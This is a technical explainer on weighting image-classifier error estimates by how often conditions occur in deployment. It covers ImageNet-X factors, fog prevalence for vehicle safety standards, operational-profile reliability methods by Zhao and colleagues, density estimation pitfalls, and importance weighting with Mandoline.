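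Exposure time is an even weaker guide to motion blur, because blur also depends on speed. If the scene turns at $\omega$ radians per second relative to the camera, an exposure of $t$ seconds smears it by

$$b = F\,\omega\,t$$

pixels, where $F$ is the number of pixels per radian. With Greene's usual lens setting, and pictures shrunk to a height of 256 pixels, $F$ is about 256. A hand that turns the camera by one degree per second smears a 1/60-second exposure by less than a tenth of a pixel. A cyclist who crosses five metres away at five metres per second leaves a smear of about four pixels. The two pictures would have the same exposure time in their files.

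Greene's procedure also removed most causes of blur in ordinary photographs. At a typical site, 72 of the 84 pictures came from a camera on a tripod, and Greene avoided people in the frame wherever possible. These choices suit research on scenes, but they make the collection a poor model for photographs of children or pets.

The mix of places is artificial too. Greene aimed for at least three locations in each of 260 categories, so fabric stores count about as much as bedrooms. If half of indoor photographs and 5% of outdoor ones needed an ISO above 400, a collection like this one, with 49% of its locations indoors, would have 27% of its photographs above 400. Someone who takes 80% of their pictures indoors would have 41%. Most people also use phones, whose small sensors collect less light and produce more noise at the same ISO, although many phones merge several frames to reduce the noise.

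A developer can avoid these problems by reading the camera settings stored in pictures from the app's own users, then labelling a few hundred pictures at each ISO level. But many websites and messaging services strip these settings from picture files, so this works only for some deployments.

### Labels on existing datasets

Labels describe the pictures themselves, so they can cover conditions that no camera records, such as pose. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. Annotators compared each image with three prototypes, the images of the same class that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence, and marked which of 16 factors differed. They also described the differences in words, and a language model used this text to identify the main difference.

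The table gives each factor's share of the images, calculated from the published counts.

| Factor | Validation images | Validation images where it is the main difference | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose or position | 79.7% | 30.1% | 86.2% |
| Background | 70.9% | 29.5% | 80.2% |
| Pattern | 30.8% | 11.9% | 57.3% |
| Colour | 26.0% | 12.3% | 31.3% |
| Subcategory (such as breed) | 7.2% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
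| Smaller object | 5.7% | 2.9% | 9.9% |
| Shape | 3.8% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Multiple objects | 3.7% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Partial view | 3.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Texture | 1.8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Style | 1.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Darker | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Larger object | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Blocked by an object | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Blocked by a person | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Brighter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

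Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measure how much a factor raises error by dividing a model's error on images where that factor is the main difference by the model's overall error. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, this ratio was between 2.0 and 2.1 for texture, subcategory and objects that block the view, which implies an error of about 33%, compared with 16% overall. For ResNet-50, the ratio was about 2.5 for texture and 2.0 for multiple objects. Most models did comparatively well on changes of pose, pattern, background and colour.

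A factor's share of the mistakes is its share of the images times its error ratio. Texture, subcategory and blocked views are the main difference in about 2% of images, so they account for only about 4% of the transformer's mistakes. Some of these mistakes may be due to wrong labels in ImageNet. When the researchers checked the original labels against corrected ones, the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where models had high error rates. The samples can also be small. Only 80 images have a blocking object as their main difference, so an error rate of 33% on them has a margin of about ten percentage points either way.

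These shares describe only how ImageNet photographs differ from the prototypes. A pose share of 80% means that in 80% of the photographs, the object's pose or position differs from that in three pictures that were easy for a particular network, so the viewpoint need not be unusual. "Darker" likewise means darker than the prototypes, which may themselves be dim. The 16 factors don't include blur or noise.

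Even within ImageNet, the shares vary. Annotators ticked "pattern" for 31% of validation images and 57% of training images, a gap far too large to come from sampling error. ImageNet's makers collected both sets in the same way, so the difference probably comes from the annotation, which used a slightly different form for the training images. The shares also vary by class. Pictures of dogs differ more in pose and background than other pictures, and less in colour and pattern. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images in every class, so its shares may not match those of an app for pet owners that receives mostly pictures of dogs.

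One result from ImageNet-X suggests that precise weights for these factors would seldom change a ranking. Among 209 models, those with similar overall accuracy also had very similar accuracy on each factor. But training choices can give models different strengths. Varying the colours of training images more strongly made ResNet-50 more robust to changes in colour and brightness but less robust to changes in pose. An evaluator comparing two such versions needs to know which of these changes occur in users' pictures.

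*ViDA-UGC* (Liao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines flaws in user-generated photographs instead of differences in content. Five people examined each of 11,534 images, drew boxes around any of ten kinds of distortion, and rated the overall quality. "Low clarity" was the most common distortion, followed by underexposure and jagged edges. Motion blur was among the rarest.

Giving motion blur a low weight on this evidence would be a mistake. The images came from existing quality datasets, collections for training image-enhancement software, in-house data and the first frames of videos. A program then selected images so that features such as sharpness, colourfulness and contrast were spread roughly evenly. If 5% of uploaded pictures fall in the least sharp of five levels, a program that picks equal numbers from each level will take 20% of its selection from that one. The selection could therefore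 have made low clarity several times more common than in the original pictures. "Low clarity" is also a broad label that may include some blur from camera movement.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between distortions but believe it mirrors the real world, and they cite experience to support their view that low clarity is the most common. They may be right about the order, but their counts can't confirm it because they selected the images partly by the quality they then counted.

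### Exposure in vehicle safety standards

Car safety standards formally account for how often dangerous situations arise. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. A classifier that misreads a foggy road falls under that standard.

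*Risk Management Core* (2023) discusses ISO 26262's definition of a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation. Brake failure while approaching a crossing is one example. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers rate exposure to the situation from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently"), often with values from industry tables. They also rate how severe the harm could be and how well a driver could prevent it. The sum of the three ratings determines the risk class, provided none is zero. If each step up a rating scale represents roughly the same multiple, adding the ratings amounts to multiplying the situation's frequency by the chance and size of harm.

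ISO 21448 also separates how often a triggering condition occurs from exposure to the scenario in which it can do harm, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes. For example, fog is a triggering condition, and approaching a stopped car is a scenario. Fog on an empty road may cause classification errors without hurting anyone.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, turn this distinction into a calculation. For one scenario $S$, the probability of a crash caused by a perception error is

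$$P(\text{crash}) = P(S)\;P(M \mid S)\;P(\text{crash} \mid S, M)$$

where $M$ is a run of errors long enough to be dangerous. The three factors are the exposure, the misperception rate and the crash rate. They then split the misperception rate by condition:

$$P(M \mid S) = \sum_j P(c_j \mid S)\;P(M \mid S, c_j)$$

Each weight $P(c_j \mid S)$ is the prevalence of $c_j$ within scenario $S$, which can differ from its prevalence over all driving. For example, rain is more common on slippery roads than on roads in general.

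Their worked example uses a program that finds cars in lidar (laser scanner) data, so only the method carries over to cameras, not the numbers. A car is stopped ahead, and a run counts as dangerous if the program misses it in at least 14 frames, out of no more than 55. The one special condition is a crowded scene, with more than ten objects within 40 metres. All the data come from KITTI, a dataset recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer weather.

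| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car missed, per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper 99% limit on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on dangerous runs | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

With upper limits for the shares as well, the total misperception rate is at most about 0.01% per approach, and crowded scenes contribute 89% of it. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, but the limit for these scenes is high because it is based on only 67 frames, and the requirement of 14 misses magnifies the uncertainty. When the same formula uses the measured rates instead, crowded scenes contribute less than 1%. A larger sample of crowded scenes would therefore improve this estimate far more than a better count of how common crowds are.

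Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and, to be cautious, a crash after every dangerous run. These assumptions give a limit of about one crash per 5,000 kilometres for this scenario. The measured rates would give about one per 850,000 kilometres. Both figures assume that misses are independent from frame to frame, and the researchers concede that this assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, which a detector may miss repeatedly.

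Exposure can also depend on the vehicle. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that frequencies from human driving may not fit automated cars, which can drive differently. A carmaker that knows its detector does badly on busy roads can lower the exposure by programming the car to avoid them. The list of conditions may be incomplete as well. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the list of factors in ISO 21448 is not exhaustive, and propose a statistical test to find scenes that the known conditions don't explain.

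### From foggy days to foggy pictures

Salay and colleagues suggest using weather bureau data to find how often rain and poor visibility occur. Hemmerick's *Days with Fog* tabulates official observations of fog in Canada from 1941 to 1970. A day counts as foggy if fog cut visibility below five eighths of a mile (about one kilometre) at any time in the 24 hours. Toronto's international airport averaged 40.4 such days a year.

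That is 11% of days, but a benchmark needs the share of images. The next table uses this figure to estimate that share for a fleet of cars around the airport whose cameras record at a constant rate. Only the first row comes from the weather record. The other rows depend on illustrative assumptions.

| Quantity | Assumption added | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Days with fog | none | 11.1% |
| Hours with fog | fog lasts three hours on a foggy day | 1.4% |
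| Kilometres driven in fog | the fleet covers half its usual distance per hour | 0.7% |
| Images recorded in fog | cars drive 20% slower, so they record more images per kilometre | 0.9% |
| Images degraded by fog | one foggy image in five has visibility below 130 metres | 0.17% |

The last step depends on what the classifier has to recognise. A standard approximation is that an object at distance $d$ keeps a share $e^{-3d/V}$ of its contrast when the visibility is $V$. A car 30 metres away keeps 91% of its contrast at a visibility of one kilometre, and loses more than half only when visibility is below 130 metres. The table counts an image as "degraded" when the object loses at least half its contrast. For a sign 230 metres away, every image in officially defined fog would be degraded, and the prevalence would be 0.9%.

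Which row to use depends on the purpose. For a fixed roadside camera that records day and night, the relevant figure is the share of hours with fog. An insurer calculating crashes per kilometre needs the kilometres driven in fog. A frequency weight for the fleet's classifier should use the share of images degraded by fog, which is about one sixty-fourth of the share of days with fog.

The starting figure is also uncertain. The weather station in Toronto's city centre averaged only 11.1 foggy days, and using that figure would divide every row by 3.6. Nearly a third of the 237 stations in the network did not observe around the clock, so they could miss fog at night. Hourly records could replace the three-hour assumption, but Hemmerick cautions that one set of hourly records isn't comparable because it counts fog with visibility up to six miles.

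Driving datasets can't supply the missing shares. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), researchers drove 10,000 kilometres through northern Europe in February and December. About 17% of their labelled frames show fog, but they chose which frames to label so as to balance the types of scene. *FogDrive* (2026) uses simulated driving instead, partly because real fog comes with changes in lighting and traffic. Simulation helps measure the error that fog of a given thickness causes, but not how often such fog occurs.

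A fleet operator can replace most of the assumptions by matching the time and place of its own images to hourly weather reports. If one in five images from foggy hours is degraded, labelling about 500 of them should yield 100 degraded images. Finding that many in a random sample of all images would require labelling about 58,000. The operator must also check images from the other hours, because a weather station can miss fog in a nearby valley. If 0.1% of those images were degraded, the overall prevalence would be 0.27% instead of 0.17%. Ruling out a 0.1% rate in those hours takes about 3,000 images with no degraded ones, by the rule of three.

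## Estimating the probability of every possible input

Counts, camera settings and weather records only cover conditions that someone thought to look for. A more ambitious method, which needs no named conditions, estimates how probable every possible image is and how often the classifier is wrong in each small region of similar images, then combines the two estimates. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed this method in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* and tested it on five datasets.

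### The quantity to estimate

Zhao and colleagues measure reliability by the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which is the chance that a classifier mislabels the next image it receives. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible images and $q(x)$ is the operational profile, the pmi is

$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. When pixel values vary continuously, any single image has probability zero, so $q(x)$ is a density: the probability per unit of volume around $x$. The integral adds up the probability of all the images the classifier gets wrong. This is the expected error in deployment, as in earlier sections, but without a division into conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses the same definition and treats a careful description of the input distribution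 as a key requirement when engineers define where a system may operate.

A tester can estimate $\lambda$ without knowing $q$ by labelling a random sample of images from deployment and counting the classifier's mistakes. But labels are expensive, and by the rule of three, showing that the pmi is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 labelled images, all classified correctly.

Zhao and colleagues try to use each label to test many images. A picture of a cat still shows a cat if its pixel values change slightly, so a tester can generate thousands of slightly altered copies and run the classifier on them without more labels. The operational profile then determines how much weight each neighbourhood of similar images gets.

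### Four steps in two dimensions

Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company, published a practice problem small enough to apply the whole method to. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, so it consists of two numbers, whereas a photograph consists of thousands. The classifier must assign each point to a class.

Zhao and colleagues first cut the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should share one true label. They rely on Yang and colleagues' 2020 finding that in common image datasets, pictures from different classes are at least some distance $2r$ apart, measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate or pixel value. They estimate from the distances between points with different labels that $r$ is 0.004013, and make the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells. The estimate of $r$ can only shrink as data accumulate, because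 a new point may lie closer to the other class than any earlier one, so they recommend recutting the cells whenever the estimate changes much.

Next they estimate $Q_i$, the probability that the next point falls in cell $i$. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump $K$, such as a bell curve, on each of the $n$ observed points $X_j$ and averages the bumps. In $d$ dimensions, with bumps of width $h$,

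$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right), \qquad \hat Q_i = v\,\hat q(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the centre of the cell and $v$ is its area, here 0.000016. This step needs no labels. Repeating it on randomly resampled versions of the data shows how uncertain each $\hat Q_i$ is.

The third step is to estimate the cell's error rate $\lambda_i$. Zhao and colleagues sample points uniformly from the cell, run the classifier on them, and count how many predictions differ from the cell's true label. If the cell contains observed points of only one class, that class is the true label. If it contains points of several classes, they set $\lambda_i$ to 1 as a precaution. For an empty cell, they use the label that the classifier predicts most often there.

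Finally, they add up the products. They treat all the $Q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ as independent, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{E}[Q_i]$$

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[Q_i] + \mathbb{E}[Q_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[Q_i]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an estimate and $\mathbb{V}$ for its variance. The term with $\mathbb{V}[Q_i]$ matters most in cells where the classifier often errs, and the term with $\mathbb{E}[Q_i]^2$ in cells that are common. A tester can compare them to decide whether to collect more operational data or run more tests. If $\lambda$ is roughly normally distributed, its upper bound at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

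$$U_{1-\alpha} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda] + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 97.5% confidence.

The variance is probably too small, because the $Q_i$ are far from independent. The bump width $h$ in this example is 0.2, or 50 cells, so the same observed points determine the estimates for thousands of neighbouring cells, and those estimates tend to be too high or too low together. If the estimated probabilities of 2,500 cells with equal error rates were all off by the same amount, the standard deviation would be 50 times what the formula gives. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics tractable.

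### What the weighting changed

Besides the Siemens problem, the researchers used two synthetic sets of points, one sparse and one dense, and two image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs. In the table, the "average over cells" column weights every tested cell equally, and the next column weights each cell by its estimated probability.

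| Dataset | Cells tested | Test error | Average over cells | Weighted by profile | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 62,500 | 0.018 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse points | 62,500 | 0.080 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.008 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.024 | 0.107 | 0.037 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.234 | none |

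If the $m$ cells cover all the probability, the difference between the two averages is

$$\sum_i Q_i\lambda_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lambda_i = m\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q_i,\lambda_i)$$

so weighting matters only if common cells have higher or lower error rates than rare ones. In the Siemens problem, the boundary between the classes runs near the middle of the square. Most mistakes happen there, and so do most inputs, so weighting raised the estimate by 64%. On MNIST it lowered the estimate by about two thirds, because the classifier did better in the more probable cells. An unweighted average would thus have been too optimistic in one case and too pessimistic in the other.

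On CIFAR-10 the weighting made almost no difference. This can happen when all the cells are about equally probable, or when probability and error rate are unrelated. In later experiments on CIFAR-10, the same group attributed the small effect to the first cause, a flat profile.

The upper bounds in the table don't follow from the published variances. The table lists the variance for the Siemens problem as 0.000004. If so, the standard deviation is 0.002, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.0049 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088. The published bound is 0.0049, which is the result if you leave out the square root. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the correct bound is 1.8 times as high as the published one.

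The gap between the weighted estimates and the test errors is harder to dismiss. The method assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error estimates the same $\lambda$ as the weighted estimate. Yet it is nearly four times as large for the Siemens problem and almost ten times as large for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues take the low error rates in the cells as a sign that the classifiers are robust.

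The vote in empty cells is another likely cause. If a classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere in an empty cell, the vote makes that answer the true label, and the cell's error rate is zero. This would hide more mistakes where data are sparse, because more cells are empty there. The table fits this explanation, since the test error for the dense points is only 1.5 times the weighted estimate.

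### Why images defeat the full method

Dividing each side of a square into ten steps gives 100 cells. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's brightness into ten steps gives $10^{784}$ cells. Doing the same for the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture gives $10^{3072}$. Nobody can test the classifier in every cell. Coarser cells don't help, because even two steps per pixel leave about $10^{236}$ cells for MNIST.

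Estimating the density becomes just as difficult. By a standard result for smooth densities in $d$ dimensions, halving the typical error of a kernel density estimate takes $2^{(d+4)/2}$ times as many observations. That is 8 times as many in 2 dimensions, 64 times in 8, 1,024 times in 16, and more than $10^{118}$ times in 784.

Zhao and colleagues first compress the images. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces each picture to a few numbers (8 for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and rebuilds an approximate copy from them. They divide this compressed space into cells and estimate the density there. To find a cell's error rate, they go back to full pictures and add small random changes to samples from the cell.

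Even 8 dimensions contain too many cells to test them all. If each of the 8 numbers ranges over six units, there are $60^8$ cells of width 0.1, or about 170 trillion. The researchers ranked the cells by estimated probability and tested only the top 170,000 for MNIST and the top 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the published speeds of 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 for CIFAR-10, testing these cells one after another takes about 20 hours and 43 hours, respectively.

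To allow for untested cells, they suggest assuming that the classifier is always wrong there. The resulting upper bound depends heavily on how much of the probability the tested cells hold. If the error rate on tested cells is 3.7%, the total error rate is at most 4.7% when those cells hold 99% of the probability, and at most 23% when they hold 80%.

A density estimate also reproduces any selection that went into the dataset. The makers of CIFAR-10 chose to include exactly 6,000 pictures of each of its ten classes. A profile fitted to it therefore makes frogs and trucks equally common, whatever an app's users photograph, which may partly explain why weighting changed so little there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that developers often balance their training data. They suggest fitting the profile to other images, for example from earlier products or simulations, which experts could adjust.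 Fitting needs no labels, so a developer could also use the pictures that an app already receives.

Finally, the method assumes that all variations inside a cell are equally likely. For pictures, this means changing every pixel independently by a random amount. But two real photographs of the same scene usually differ in lighting, focus or camera angle, which change many pixels together. The researchers expect uniform variation to be common in very small cells, but say that a safety argument would have to justify the assumption.

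### Dense regions and common pictures

Neural networks now estimate image densities from far less data than the calculation for kernel methods suggests is necessary. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained networks on ImageNet photographs converted to greyscale and shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly the same density to every image. This agreement shows that the estimates are stable, though both networks could share a bias. Guth and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee of accuracy, but good scores on new images suggest that any shared bias is small.

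Their results also show that an image's density does not indicate how common images of its kind are. Among 50,000 test images from the same ordinary collection, the highest density was about $10^{14,000}$ times the lowest. Both extremes can appear in one collection because probability is density times volume. Images full of fine texture have a lower density than images of a small object on a blank background, but there are vastly more of them. Guth and colleagues estimate that about $10^{5,180}$ of the $10^{9,860}$ possible grey images of this size look like ImageNet photographs.

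Testing only the most probable cells is risky. If all cells are the same size, ranking them by probability is the same as ranking them by density. In pixel space, a tester would then test only plain backgrounds, even if most users sent pictures of grass, crowds and bookshelves. Compressing the images reduces the differences in volume between these kinds of image, but may not remove them.

Density is also a poor guide to how often the conditions in robustness benchmarks occur. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found that blurring a picture raises the density it gets from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The pictures with the highest densities were blurry or looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the density estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information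 in the picture, and simpler pictures got higher densities.

*Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports very high likelihoods for sketches and other renditions that are rare in the training data. Guth and colleagues found that lowering an image's contrast raises its density, while changing its brightness has little effect. A foggy copy of a street scene would therefore probably get a higher density than the clear original.

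None of this makes blur, cartoons or fog common. If $B$ is the set of all blurred pictures, the prevalence of blur is

$$\pi_{\text{blur}} = \int_B q(x)\,dx$$

and calculating it requires knowing which pictures belong to $B$ and how much volume they fill, as well as the density. The share of blurred pictures in a random sample from deployment estimates the same integral directly, and its margin of error doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

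### What later versions changed

The same group revised the method in a longer work about safety arguments for robots. For images, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, no longer try to cover the whole space. They draw a small region, or ball, around each collected image and pick $k$ balls at random. Each ball gets a weight equal to its estimated probability under the profile. If $u_i$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to ball $i$, the estimate and its variance become

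$$\hat\lambda = \sum_i u_i\,\lambda_i, \qquad \mathbb{V}[\hat\lambda] = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_i u_i\,(\lambda_i - \hat\lambda)^2$$

This version has no empty cells, because each ball starts from a collected image with a known label. Dong and colleagues argue that most empty cells would have stayed empty anyway, since few arrangements of pixels make a plausible picture. Random selection also replaces the ranking by probability. However, they assume that errors in the estimated weights and error rates are negligible compared with the effect of sampling only $k$ balls.

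Weighting the balls by density counts frequency twice if the collected images already follow the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues assume. A common kind of picture supplies more balls, and each of those balls also gets a larger weight. Suppose 90% of deployed pictures are of type A and 10% are of type B, and the density of A is nine times that of B. In a random sample, the plain average gives B its correct share of 10%. After weighting by density, the shares are in the ratio 0.9 × 9 to 0.1 × 1, and B's share falls to 1.2%. The plain average over balls is therefore the better estimate if the collected images follow the profile.

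The estimate for MNIST fell from 3.7% in the first version to 0.047% in the second, for a classifier with the same test error of about 2.4%. Double counting may partly explain the drop, but the two versions also chose their regions differently, so the cause isn't certain. For CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 23% to 32%.

Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes.

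| Dataset and training | Error on test images | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier is better by 8 points on the test images, but the adversarially trained one is better by 22 points inside the balls. In a deployment that mixed the two kinds of image, the adversarially trained classifier would be the better choice only if more than about 26% of the images resembled those in the balls. This threshold comes from the flip-point formula used to compare VGG-19 and ResNet-18.

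That seems unlikely for ordinary photographs. The balls for CIFAR-10 have a radius of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Uniform noise of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.04 after conversion to greyscale, five times what Greene measured in the median photograph from the New York area. The images at the centres of the balls have also lost detail, because they are the autoencoder's reconstructions. The assumption about variation inside a cell can therefore determine which classifier looks better.

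Dong and colleagues also tested two robots. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the profile was fairly flat, so weighting changed little. For a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, adversarial training lowered average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 99% to 80%. They warn that a loss this large can make the system less reliable.

In a test on CORONET, a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, the method's estimate matched the one from 100,000 random samples. However, CORONET has only 11 inputs, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method works for photographs.

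The revised version still assumes that each small region has a single true label, that the collected images follow the profile, and that variation inside a region is uniform. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviewed 15 papers that estimate error rates under random changes to an input and found no benchmark for comparing their estimators. Zhao says that the distributions of inputs and of changes should reflect the operational profile, and that engineers must model both case by case.

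In November 2026, Zhao proposed a coarser profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes mainly about language models but includes image classifiers in the comparison. The profile gives a probability $P(d)$ to each kind of task $d$, and a separate distribution $K(x \mid d)$ describes the inputs through which users present that task. In the notation used here, the pmi becomes

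$$\lambda = \sum_d P(d)\int K(x \mid d)\,I(x)\,dx$$

For a wildlife app, a task might be "identify a deer", and $K$ would describe the distances, lighting and blur in users' pictures of deer.

This proposal drops two earlier assumptions. Zhao no longer assumes that two inputs close together, in pixels or in a compressed space, have the same correct answer, or that variation within a task is uniform. The variation has to match real use, though its distribution may be unknown. Zhao also warns against counting variation again if the profile and the sample already include it. The proposal is a research agenda, and its parts have not yet been tested together.

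Other work from 2026 also avoids a density over all inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) evaluates teams of language-model agents by dividing their inputs into a few groups according to features that predict difficulty. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged inputs belong to group $k$, the statistical model it uses, the imprecise Dirichlet model, puts the group's expected share between

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

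where $s$ is the weight given to prior opinion. With $s = 2$ and three foggy pictures among 100, the range is 2.9% to 4.9%. It covers only disagreement about the starting opinion, so the sampling error comes on top.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) estimates the rates of false alarms and missed detections directly, without using cells or groups. It treats each classification as a random draw from one fixed slice of operation. To be cautious, an assessor can calculate the worst result that any prior belief consistent with the earlier evidence would give. The estimates apply only to that slice, and only while the operational profile is stable.

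## Reweighting and sampling test images to match deployment

A developer who has a labelled test set and unlabelled images from deployment can correct the test score using only an importance weight for each test image. This doesn't require knowing the density of every possible image. If the developer can label some of the deployment images, they can instead score the classifier on those and skip the correction.

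### Importance weights

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ in the test set, $q(x)$ its probability in deployment, and $\ell(x)$ equal to 1 if the classifier mislabels it and 0 otherwise. The expected error in deployment is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so $n$ labelled test images are enough to estimate it:

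$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i)$$

A mistake on an image that is three times as probable in deployment counts three times.

A common way to estimate the weights without new labels is to train a second classifier to distinguish test images from deployment images. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a test image a 75% chance of coming from deployment, that image's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (2026) estimates weights for crop maps this way. It also states that the method works only if the classifier being evaluated makes the same mistakes in the test set and in deployment among examples with the same features.

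### Conditions that the test set lacks

Weights can't correct for a condition that never appears in the test set. In this example, the camera is used in fog, but none of the 1,000 test images show fog.

| Condition | Test images | Share in deployment | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 60% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Rain | 100 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Fog | 0 | 10% | 40% | undefined |

The true error in deployment is 8.2%, but the weighted estimate is 4.2% because it leaves out all mistakes in fog. Many evaluators rescale the weights to average one, which raises the estimate to 4.7% but assumes that foggy images are no harder to classify than the others. Collecting more clear and rainy test images would not correct either estimate.

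An irrelevant difference can cause the same failure. Suppose the deployed camera prints the date in a corner of each image and no test image has a date. Strictly speaking, the two sets then have no images in common, so every test image gets a weight of zero. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler version of this example, in which each input is two numbers and the estimate is zero however badly the classifier does.

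If a condition is scarce in the test set but not absent, the estimate is right on average but unstable. The effective sample size gives the approximate number of equally weighted images that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 30% of deployed pictures show rain and the rest are clear. If 100 of the 1,000 test images show rain, the effective sample size is about 690. If only ten do, each gets a weight of 30 and the effective sample size is about 105. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* uses the effective sample size to check whether a correction relies on many labels or on a few heavily weighted ones. However, it can't reveal that a condition is missing from the test images. In the fog example, the effective sample size is high, at 620, but the estimated error is barely half the true error.

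### Mandoline

Chen and colleagues' method, Mandoline, computes weights from a few properties that a person considers relevant instead of from whole images.

The user first writes slicing functions, each of which checks whether an image has some property, such as blur. A function can run a small program or read a label stored with the image. The user can also state which slices tend to occur together and how often each function is wrong.

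The program then applies the functions to every test image and every deployed image, which reduces each picture to a short list of answers $\phi(x)$. The list can include combinations such as "dark and noisy". Next, it fits a weight of the form

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{\delta\cdot\phi(x)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\delta\cdot\phi(x_i)}}$$

to one half of the test set, which here has $n$ images. The numbers in $\delta$ determine how much each answer raises or lowers the weight. With $m$ deployed images $x'_j$, the program chooses $\delta$ to maximise

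$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\delta\cdot\phi(x'_j) \;-\; \log\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\delta\cdot\phi(x_i)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows what this achieves:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\phi(x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \phi(x'_j)$$

Weighting makes each slice as common in the test images as it is in deployment. The last step is to average the weighted results on the other half of the test set.

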